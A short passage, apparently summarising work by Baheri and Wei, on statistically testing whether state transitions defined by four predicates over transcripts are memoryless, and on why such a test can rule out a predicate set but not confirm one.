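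Baheri and Wei tested the assumption by looking for cases in which the next state still depended on the previous state once the current one was known. With all four predicates they found none. When they deleted the confirmation predicate, the test detected a dependence in 4 of the 7 cases with enough data. But the test is too coarse to confirm the assumption as closely as the budget requires. With all four predicates, the largest difference it measured was 0.08, and randomly shuffling the same data could produce differences of up to about 0.20. It also can't detect dependence on anything further back in the transcript. Baheri and Wei conclude that the test can rule out a set of predicates but can't confirm one.
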